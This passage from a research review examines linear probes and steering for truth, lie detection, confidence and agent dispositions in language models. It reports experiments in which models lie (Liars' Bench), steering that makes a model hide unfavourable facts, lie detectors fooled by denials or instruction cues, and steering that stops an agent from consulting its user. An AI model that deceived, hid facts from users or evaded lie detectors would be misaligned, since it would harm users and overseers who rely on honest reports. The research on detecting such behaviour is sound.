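Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They take this as proof that a general direction exists and that training on a single dataset fails to find it. They are right in the sense that one direction separates honest from dishonest examples in every dataset they tested, but it could do this even if the datasets shared no signal. Suppose that honest and dishonest factual statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers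 lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) separates both pairs perfectly, even though honesty corresponds to a different coordinate in each. The transfer between the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared signal, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

A stricter test leaves the kind of lie being tested out of the training data. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran this test on the same Llama model with six datasets, most of them from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models told in various situations. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Training on five and testing on the sixth raised this to 0.850. Varied training data helps probes detect unfamiliar lies, though they still miss many.

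Post-training seems to have moved sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues compared three Llama chat models with their base models. Probes trained on general truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. These probes were more strongly regularised than those in the main test, which may be why the larger chat model scored 0.62 here and 0.55 there. The two Qwen pairs showed the same shift, but only with the stronger regularisation.

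Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift could explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not test whether restoring the older geometry reduces sycophancy, so their comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. The comparison also supports the earlier suggestion that the truth signal in Vennemeyer's experiments may differ from the one ordinary truth probes detect.

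### Comparing directions by what they read

If two truth directions are nearly perpendicular, it is natural to expect that neither will work on the other's data. Yet the probes for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, and transfer from one to the other reached an AUROC of 0.99. Ying and colleagues resolve this with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

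cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)).

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

Take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is

(1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.80,

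so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

(100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83.

The probes' weights on the second coordinate differ greatly, but the data hardly vary there, so the probes rank most examples in much the same order. Activations are an extreme case. In Ying's data, they effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and the probes' weights on the other dimensions are mostly noise, which makes similar probes look unrelated.

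The formula also gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so multiplying one coordinate by ten doesn't change the result. In Yao's example, that same rescaling moved the ordinary cosine from 1 to 0.2.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis version of the cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% is partly to be expected, because the probe trained on the target dataset is almost perfect there and its scores nearly reproduce the correct labels. The correlation between another probe's scores and these is therefore close to a direct measure of how well that other probe performs. Al Zami and colleagues point this out, and in their own data the figures were 67% and 41%. The measure also needs activations from the target dataset and a probe trained on its labels, so it cannot predict performance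 on a kind of lie for which nobody has collected data.

It does show that nearly perpendicular truth directions are weak evidence for separate notions of truth. This weakens Azizian's geometric argument and the similar argument about correctness, but not the evidence that probes fail to transfer.

### Erasing truth one kind at a time

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed directions in stages, starting with the most general. They trained a probe on all the datasets, projected its direction out of every activation, and trained a new probe on the result. Repeating this gave five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked on all the datasets. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and finally trained a probe on each dataset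 alone. These last probes were still accurate on their own datasets but close to chance on almost all the others.

In a second experiment, the team looked for directions between these extremes. They erased all the linear information about one kind of truth, such as definitional, then trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the other kinds were still almost perfect on their own data. If all five kinds had depended on one shared direction, erasing it would have made every probe fail. The new probes transferred well to some datasets and failed on others, depending on which kind the team had erased. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared information lay in subspaces common to three to six datasets, and little lay in any direction that was universal or specific to one dataset.

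Some of the specific directions may mostly detect how the false statements were written rather than truth. A language model wrote most of these statements by altering true ones, often by inserting "not" or changing a number. A probe that detects such edits would do well on statements written in the same way and fail elsewhere, as a topic-specific truth direction would. The team asked for varied edits to reduce this risk, but acknowledges that the datasets may still contain such cues.

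### Why a direction can read truth but steer badly

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B along these directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, which lowered the odds by about 7%. The changes were larger when the model already favoured the correct answer, and steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

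The example with coordinates shows how a good reading direction can be a poor steering direction. On factual questions, a probe along (1, 1) works because the first coordinate encodes truth and the second stays near zero. Steering along (1, 1) changes both coordinates, and the change in the second is unrelated to the facts and may affect the answer in other ways. Ying and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy. Consistent with this, steering along the sycophancy-specific direction harmed factual answers more than steering along the general one. The general direction raised the probability of both the right and wrong answers, but raised the wrong one more. These effects are small and come from one model at one steering strength, so they are only weak evidence that general truth directions can't steer.

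A direction for deceptive characters had a larger effect. Al Zami and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play roles such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower, and took the difference in mean activations between the deceptive and the honest roles. They then used this direction to steer the model in 27 scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Replies scored 1 for revealing the fact, 0.5 for partly revealing it and 0 for hiding it, and steering lowered the average score from 0.48 to 0.20. Two random directions did not have this effect. The steered replies also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may change the model's persona more than its handling of truth.

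### What lie detectors respond to

Several datasets used to train lie detectors pair honest replies with one instruction and dishonest replies with another, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues showed this with 15 characters who deny established facts, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. When each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the eight earlier probes they tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. They then placed the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt. Two of the better probes fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and from 0.90 to 0.33, while others barely changed.

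In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply was either a correct "(13)" or an incorrect "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the false answer as more honest. The one exception scored 0.96, but it ranked answers backwards in other tests.

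The team trained its own probe on ordinary facts and on questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, which separates truth from obedience in the training data. The probe scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. A linear probe can therefore still recover information about what the assistant would say while the model plays a character who denies it. The probe also had perfect scores on the formatting test and two others, but the team had designed its training data to remove the confusions those tests check for.

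When Long and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to assess statements incorrectly, its accuracy on affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Probes could still predict whether it would answer "True" or "False". But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and when a model nearly always gives the opposite of the truth, a probe can predict its answer by detecting whether the statement is true and reversing the result. The result doesn't show whether the activations represent the truth, the planned answer or both.

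### Seven probes on four kinds of lie

Lie detectors may fail because a straight boundary is the wrong shape for separating deceptive from honest replies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this in *Beyond Liars' Bench* by comparing seven kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. One adds products of pairs of features, so its boundary can curve. Another uses Bürger's two directions for truth and polarity. A third repeatedly removes the direction it has just found. A fourth, the follow-up probe, uses activations recorded after the model is asked whether its last reply was deceptive.

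The table gives AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the four datasets, the model claims a false identity (such as being human), denies knowing the user's gender, gives a wrong answer to a question about hazardous topics, or denies knowing the answer to such a question.

| Probe | False identity | Hidden gender | Wrong answer | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
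| With feature products | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Difference in means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Repeated removal | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Follow-up question | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Trained on the same kind of lie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last row are ordinary linear probes trained on half of the dataset they were tested on, and they detect every kind of lie fairly well. A straight boundary is therefore adequate for each kind, but the right boundary differs between kinds. Allowing the boundary to curve did not help on average.

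Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and found that the best type of lie to train on depended on the test set and the layer. A mixture of all three was never the best. They did not thoroughly test the differences for statistical significance, so small gaps between probes are weak evidence that one is better.

Every type of probe scores far below chance on denied knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial as the reverse of a direct fabrication. Al Zami's results suggest a simpler cause, that the probes treat denials as honest. In Llama's version of the dataset, 125 of 139 lies deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of 2,000 honest replies do. A rule that labels every denial a lie therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model. A probe that treats denials as honest would score about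 0.08, close to the values in the table.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Three directions built from deceptive and honest roles now scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. (Random directions can score this high because the lies and honest replies follow different questions.)

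The researchers also built a direction based on whether the model can answer a question. They wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model can answer and after 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference in means. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, both above the range for random directions. The result was marginal in Qwen and absent in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. These results are the most direct evidence here that a probe can detect hidden knowledge when the replies are worded identically, but differences between the questions could explain part of the effect.

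A probe can rank replies well and still fail as a detector. One of Al Zami's supervised probes reached an AUROC of 0.936 on denied knowledge in Llama, but at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, it detected none of the 139 lies.

### Whether deception is an unstable state

All these probes assume that honesty varies along a line. Honest and deceptive answers might instead form separate states, one more stable than the other. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Think Before You Lie*, using dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option, so the experiment measures whether it advises deception, not whether it lies itself.

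Models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the activations changed many deceptive recommendations into honest ones, but far fewer honest ones into deceptive ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of activation space.

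A general preference for honesty would produce much the same pattern. If a model recommended honesty in 80% of independent samples on every dilemma, a new sample would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones, even if neither state was more stable. This objection applies less to the team's analysis of reasoning. They took equal numbers of cases where reasoning had changed the answer in each direction, and checked which option the model favoured after every sentence. Stretches favouring honesty were longer on average and tended to lengthen more as the reasoning went on.

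The most direct test of separate states interpolated between activations. Yuan and colleagues took the activations just before the final answer in two reasoning traces that led to the same recommendation and the same option letter. They moved from one to the other along an arc and checked whether the probability of that letter stayed above 50%. In Gemma 3 12B, it did for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs, which they interpreted as a sign of gaps between separate regions of deception. In Qwen 3 4B, all honest and deceptive pairs passed. With strong noise added, 172 honest and 164 deceptive pairs passed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

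The Gemma result may not be evidence of holes. The paper describes these as last-layer activations, and if they are that layer's output, only a normalisation step and the final dot products remain. A token with more than half of the probability at both ends of a path must then keep more than half along the whole path, because its log-probability never falls below the lower of its two end values. The 31 failures would have to come from pairs in which one end was already below 50%. The same number of deceptive pairs, 161, passed when the researchers added noise, as expected if the failures came from the ends. Interpolating at an earlier layer, between answers that both start well above 50%, would be a fairer test of whether deceptive answers form separate regions.

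## Confidence as a graded quantity or two clusters

Confidence seems the trait most likely to be a scale, since people already express it as a percentage. But researchers use the word for at least four different things. Suppose a model wrongly answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

- The spread of the output distribution is how widely the model divides probability among possible next tokens. It is small if "Sydney" gets 95%.
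- The internal correctness signal is whatever in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones. A probe might flag "Sydney" as wrong despite the 95%.
- Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%".
- A confident tone is a lack of hedging. "It's Sydney" sounds surer than "It might be Sydney".

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is the usual measure of how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. High entropy need not mean that the model lacks knowledge, because a model predicting the roll of a fair die should give each face one-sixth. It is also unclear what in a model's activations corresponds to entropy. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language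 Models*, measured how sharply the activations of two older models turn from one token to the next. Sharper turns went with higher entropy, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so they accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in entropy.

### Distance to two averages

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the correctness signal. It covers 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and mainly uses the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. The researchers supplied these answers themselves and recorded the activation at the last token. The labels therefore mark whether each supplied answer is true, so the signal is closely related to the truth directions in the previous section.

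A linear probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues tested how many dimensions the probe needed using partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels. Performance peaked at between two and eight dimensions in every model and then fell. In GPT-2 it dropped from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, because the probe was mostly fitting noise in the extra directions. The first direction accounts for most of the probe's performance, since adding more improved the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.07. The best number of dimensions may also depend on how many labelled examples are available.

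Within this small subspace, a very simple rule matched the trained probe to within 0.02. It uses only the average activation for correct answers, μc, and the average for incorrect ones, μi:

conf(x) = e^(−|x − μc|) / (e^(−|x − μc|) + e^(−|x − μi|)),

where |x − μ| is the distance from the activation x to an average. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the full-data score. Using two or three averages for each class made the results slightly worse, so Cho and colleagues conclude that each class forms a single cluster.

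The formula's score varies smoothly between μi and μc, even if the model only ever produces activations near those two points. If μi is at 0 and μc is at 4 on a line, an activation at 2 scores 0.5, one at 3 scores 0.88, and one at 4 scores 0.98. An activation at 5 also scores 0.98, because it is one unit farther from both points than an activation at 4. A score of 0.7 is therefore no evidence that the model represents a 70% chance of being right.

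Steering Qwen2-7B-Instruct along the probe's direction had a small but steady effect. Its error rate on 617 questions fell from 61% at strength −5 to 52% at strength 5, while a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. As with refusal, these rates are averages over questions, so they could change gradually even if individual answers switch abruptly at different strengths.

Cho and colleagues estimated how many dimensions matter causally. They learned which few coordinates would best reverse the predicted correctness, then swapped those coordinates between a correct and an incorrect example. In the five models they tested, this worked best with one to five dimensions. Erasing the correctness direction also reduced detection to chance, but they note that this doesn't show how many dimensions the signal occupies. These counts cover only predicted correctness at one layer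 of each model, not everything that influences an answer.

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, averaging between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several datasets together, excluding the one being tested, raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters. The three GPT-2 models stayed at 0.56 or below. They were also the only base models in this test, so either their size or their lack of post-training could explain the poor results.

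On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. As with the truth probes, the signal is present in each dataset, but a probe trained on one often fails on another.

The advantage of reading activations also depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, measures based on the models' outputs scored 0.44 to 0.64 in the four models compared. On the three ordinary question sets, Qwen2-7B's estimate of whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as the distance rule. A model's output and the correctness signal in its activations disagree mainly where the model has learned a popular falsehood.

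### Why two labels can't reveal a scale

A model could have a perfect confidence scale, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each equal to its chance of being right. Its confidence would still separate correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 5/6, or 0.83, because, for example, answers given with 60% confidence are wrong 40% of the time. A model with just two internal states, "right" and "wrong", would have the same AUROC if it were in the appropriate state for five-sixths of its correct answers and five-sixths of its incorrect ones. Both models yield an average for correct answers, an average for incorrect answers and a direction between them, so Cho's labels are not enough to distinguish the models.

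The overlap between the probe's scores for correct and incorrect answers counts against two clean clusters with empty space between them, but noise around two states could produce the same overlap. If the two sets of scores form equally large bell curves of the same width, the combined distribution dips in the middle only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.92. Four of Cho's 11 models fall below that. Even at 0.97, the highest AUROC among the 11, there would be about 80% as many answers midway between the averages as at the peaks.

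Graded labels would help test whether confidence is a scale or two states. Researchers can get them by asking a model the same question 50 times and recording how often it is right. Questions that the model gets right half the time should produce activations midway between the two extremes if confidence is a scale, and activations split between the extremes if there are two states. The average falls in the middle either way, so researchers have to look at individual questions.

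Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how often the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would answer correctly, using activations from before it began its answer. Positions along the probe's direction correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. This is better evidence for a scale than a separation of right from wrong answers would be, but it isn't decisive. If accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a signal with only two values that switched at an accuracy of 0.5 would correlate with them at 0.87.

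### Numerical estimates on a curve

Numbers make a cleaner test because researchers can set the true value. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution.

They varied the mean from 300 to 700 while holding the standard deviation at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 while holding the mean at 500. At the commas, where the model predicts the next number, the activations formed a smooth curve in both cases. Nearby means had similar activations, and the researchers could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400. Probes for unrelated categories would probably not interpolate like this. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from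 350 became less accurate as they tested it on higher pairs of means, so no single direction worked across the whole range.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift the mean of a model's output distribution from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. When they moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line, halfway to the average for 700, the mean reached 500 but the distribution became much wider. Following a curve fitted through the averages for intermediate means kept the standard deviation closer to 100. A method based on the probes also worked, but only between about 300 and 500.

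A straight path doesn't have to widen the distribution. If the output scores changed evenly along the path and both ends were exact normal distributions, the distribution halfway along would be normal, with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The widening probably comes from the normalisation step before the output, or from the scores for numbers far from the mean, which may not follow a normal curve exactly.

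Wide distributions can also occur without steering. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's distribution adjusted quickly, but the distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering may therefore have pushed the model towards a state it also enters when the evidence changes.

These results are the clearest example here of a graded estimate, but they may not carry over to assistants. The models had no post-training. Llama has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its entire estimate is visible in one prediction, whereas an assistant can word the same answer in many ways. The standard deviation also measures how much the numbers vary, not how likely the model is to be wrong, so a model can be quite sure that the right standard deviation is 200. And nobody can set the "true" level of refusal or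 sycophancy in a prompt as precisely as the mean of a list.

### Steering stated confidence

A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that in Gemma 3 27B six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The model forms a confidence signal at the line break just after its answer, around layers 21 to 25, and later layers carry it to where the model states its rating. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, and stronger steering changed it more. Replacing the activation there in a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

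Miao and Ungar measured the response to steering at more strengths. They wrote 11 versions of a prompt that led models to state confidence levels from low to high. To get a steering direction, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75 on each question. The direction therefore leaves out the middle ratings, although the prompts covered them. They scaled it to the typical length of an activation and steered the models while asking for a rating without an answer. The table gives average stated confidence out of 100. For the two Instruct models, the steering vector came from the corresponding base model.

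| Steering strength | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 52.6 | 11.4 | 38.6 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 39.2 | 75.5 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 62.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
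| 0.75 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 64.1 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

Average confidence rises almost monotonically with the vector's strength. Across three base models and four datasets, 70 of 72 increases in strength raised it, one left it unchanged and one lowered it by 0.2 points. Miao and Ungar also call the relationship approximately linear, which fits Llama better than Mistral and doesn't fit the assistants. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, confidence hardly changes between strengths of 0 and −0.25, then drops by 47 points at the next step. Its high starting point leaves little room for an increase, but that can't explain the sudden fall. A vector estimated in the assistant itself might give a smoother curve.

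The average confidence rating can also change smoothly while individual ratings jump between a few common values. If all of a model's ratings start at 50 and steering moves half of them to 90, the average rises to 70 even though no individual rating is 70. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

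This bunching may come from the number words rather than the internal signal. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading across the new range. In every model they tested, a 0–20 scale separated right from wrong answers better than a 0–100 scale, so the finer scale added no useful detail.

### Making stated confidence match accuracy

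A response can be monotone without being calibrated. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, answers rated 70 are right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration error by grouping answers with similar ratings and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

No single steering strength can calibrate every question, because it moves the confidence ratings for easy and hard questions together. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a strength for each question. They used their accuracy probe to set a target rating, then looked up the strength that produced that rating on average. This works only because the rating changes monotonically with strength. On mathematics problems, the calibration error of the base models fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

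The probe estimates which questions are hard, and steering only turns that estimate into a rating, so a developer could show users the probe's estimate directly. The reported confidence is also an average of 50 ratings per question, so a single rating may still be far off. When the model was asked for the rating and the solution in the same reply, steering confidence made the solutions less accurate.

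Miao and Ungar explain the original miscalibration by the angle between two probes, one that predicts accuracy and one that predicts stated confidence. The probes' cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. But nearly perpendicular probes can still give similar readings, as the comparison of truth probes showed, so this angle is weak evidence that the model has separate signals for accuracy and confidence.

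Behaviour gives better evidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, and later let them keep or withdraw each answer. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. A graded estimate of correctness could produce such a gap if models withdrew every answer below some threshold. To check this, Kumaran took four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their ratings that output probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted withdrawal (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence seems to partly reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

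A model either answers or abstains, but the signal behind that decision can still be graded. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, modelled the chance of abstaining as a logistic function of confidence and question difficulty. The fit gives a level of confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Steering Gemma 3 towards higher confidence reduced abstention, and steering it towards lower confidence increased it. These results fit a scale with a threshold, like the simple model of refusal in the first section, although two noisy states could again produce a similar curve.

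### Hedging

How confident a model sounds also corresponds to a direction in its activations. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model score how much three assistants hedged their answers. To find the direction, they contrasted the questions that drew the most hedging with those that drew the least. The two groups form separate clusters when plotted, but the researchers had left out the questions in between. Steering more strongly along the direction steadily increased average hedging.

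How much a model hedges is an unreliable guide to how much its answers vary. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy across the groups. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between this entropy and hedging was 0.59 on one question set and 0.05 on another. Steering the model's hedging to match the entropy reduced confident false answers from 32.4% to 22.3% on average, but raised refusals from 19.1% to 27.9%.

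Hedging and certainty may not be opposite ends of one scale. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles in which an object is in one of three boxes and the text rules out one or two of them. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find 20 latents that promote "might" and "could". Suppressing these latents cut correct hedging from 99% to 0%, while suppressing the 20 leading latents for certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small set of latents overrides it.

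Strengthening the uncertainty latents corrected most of the model's overconfident puzzle answers, but different puzzles needed different strengths. Of 34 such answers, 23 changed when the latents were 1.5 times as strong and 32 changed at 2.5 times. The puzzles allow only a certain or an uncertain answer, but questions about unlikely events, such as whether someone could eat soup from a bucket, allow degrees of doubt. On those questions, stronger boosts moved more of the answers from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain" and "very uncertain".

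The same latents had a much larger effect on whether the model said "I don't know" than on how it rated its confidence. Tripling their normal strength turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know". When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the same boost moved only one of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. Before the boost, the model gave a rating of 5 an average probability of 95% in those cases, and the boost lowered its expected rating only slightly.

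## Agent dispositions and what happens as steering strength rises

In most of the tests so far, stronger steering produced more of the trait, whether sycophancy or stated confidence. Agents are a harder case because they work through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. A trait like autonomy has to show in a series of actions while the model stays coherent.

### Five dispositions in one agent

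Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered five dispositions in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. The dispositions were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference, and risk calibration, which covers willingness to try new approaches and act under uncertainty. For each one, Yap built pairs of prompts meant to bring out high or low levels of the trait, and trained a linear probe on a sparse autoencoder's latents to distinguish the two. Each latent has a direction in the residual stream, and the steering vector was the sum of these directions, weighted by the probe's weights.

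The model then attempted 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions, one unsteered and 35 steered, for a total of 1,800 runs. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user.

The table shows three of the vectors. Each cell gives the average number of questions to the user per task, the average number of other tool calls, and the share of tasks with no tool call at all.

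| Strength | Autonomy | Tool use | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 / 0.30 / 38% | 1.04 / 0.30 / 38% | 1.04 / 0.30 / 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 / 0.88 / 22% | 0.78 / 0.72 / 52% | 0.58 / 0.44 / 58% |
| 2 | 0.12 / 2.10 / 30% | 0.34 / 1.48 / 58% | 0.38 / 1.22 / 46% |
| 3 | 0.02 / 1.92 / 36% | 0.26 / 4.00 / 26% | 0.00 / 0.00 / 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 100% | not tested | not tested |

Yap describes three shapes for the curve of behavior against steering strength. With the autonomy and deference vectors, the model acted more as the strength rose, then stopped using tools. The autonomy curve, which Yap calls smooth, has only five points and none between strengths 3 and 5, where the model stopped using tools.

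The tool-use vector seemed to push the model into a new mode. The share of tasks that ended without any tool call was higher than usual at strengths 1 and 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3, where 88% of the calls were web searches. The average number of calls other than questions rose at every step, without a similar jump.

The new mode may also come from a handful of runs. Yap reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread between runs. For tool use, d fell from 0.63 at strength 2 to 0.39 at strength 3, although the average number of calls more than doubled. By the usual formula, that implies a standard deviation of about 13 calls around an average of 4, so a few runs with dozens of searches must account for much of the total.

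The third shape is suppression. With the persistence and risk-calibration vectors, the model asked fewer questions but, by Yap's account, did nothing else instead.

### One axis between asking and acting

Each vector also changed the measures meant for other traits. At strength 2, all five made the model less likely to ask the user anything, and each affected some other trait at least as much as its own. Yap concludes that all five mostly move the model along one axis, between acting alone and deferring to the user. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.09, so the axis describes the model's behaviour and not a shared direction in its activations. However, most of the vectors come from different layers, which makes the angles hard to interpret.

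The behavioural measures are crude. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user a question, so the model gets a perfect score at strength 5, where it does nothing. The deference measure is the same one reversed. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors had the largest effects on autonomy by this measure, with a d of 1.29, but they mainly stopped the model from asking questions. The case for a shared axis is stronger for the other three vectors, which also significantly increased other tool calls. Even these led to different actions, since 48% of calls ran code with the autonomy vector, compared with 5% with the tool-use vector.

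Two vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. Steering towards deference reduced questions to the user at every strength, and steering towards persistence reduced the number of turns the model took. The deference prompts may explain the first result, because they covered taking instructions literally, not challenging the user and holding back suggestions, all of which a model can do without asking anything. Yap also did not test random vectors, so steering in any direction might have caused some of the drop in questions.

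Steering with the autonomy vector only while the model read the prompt had a significant effect, but steering only while it generated text did not. Yap infers that the model settles whether to ask or act before it starts writing.

### Two traits that a probe reads equally well

Yap compares tool use with risk calibration. Both probes used the same autoencoder at layer 21 and predicted their traits almost equally well, with an R² of 0.792 for tool use and 0.795 for risk calibration. Their directions were nearly perpendicular. Yap reports that the tool-use vector increased tool calls other than questions, with a d of 0.39, while the risk vector's best result was 0.00. On this view, the model represents risk calibration but doesn't use that representation to decide what to do.

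The contrast is weaker than it looks. Yap's comparison across traits gives the risk vector a d of 0.26 on the same count of tool calls at strength 2, which contradicts the 0.00. With 50 tasks per condition, 0.26 is not statistically significant, but the experiment also cannot clearly distinguish it from 0.39. Even the main autonomy result, a d of 1.01, has a wide confidence interval, from 0.60 to 1.43.

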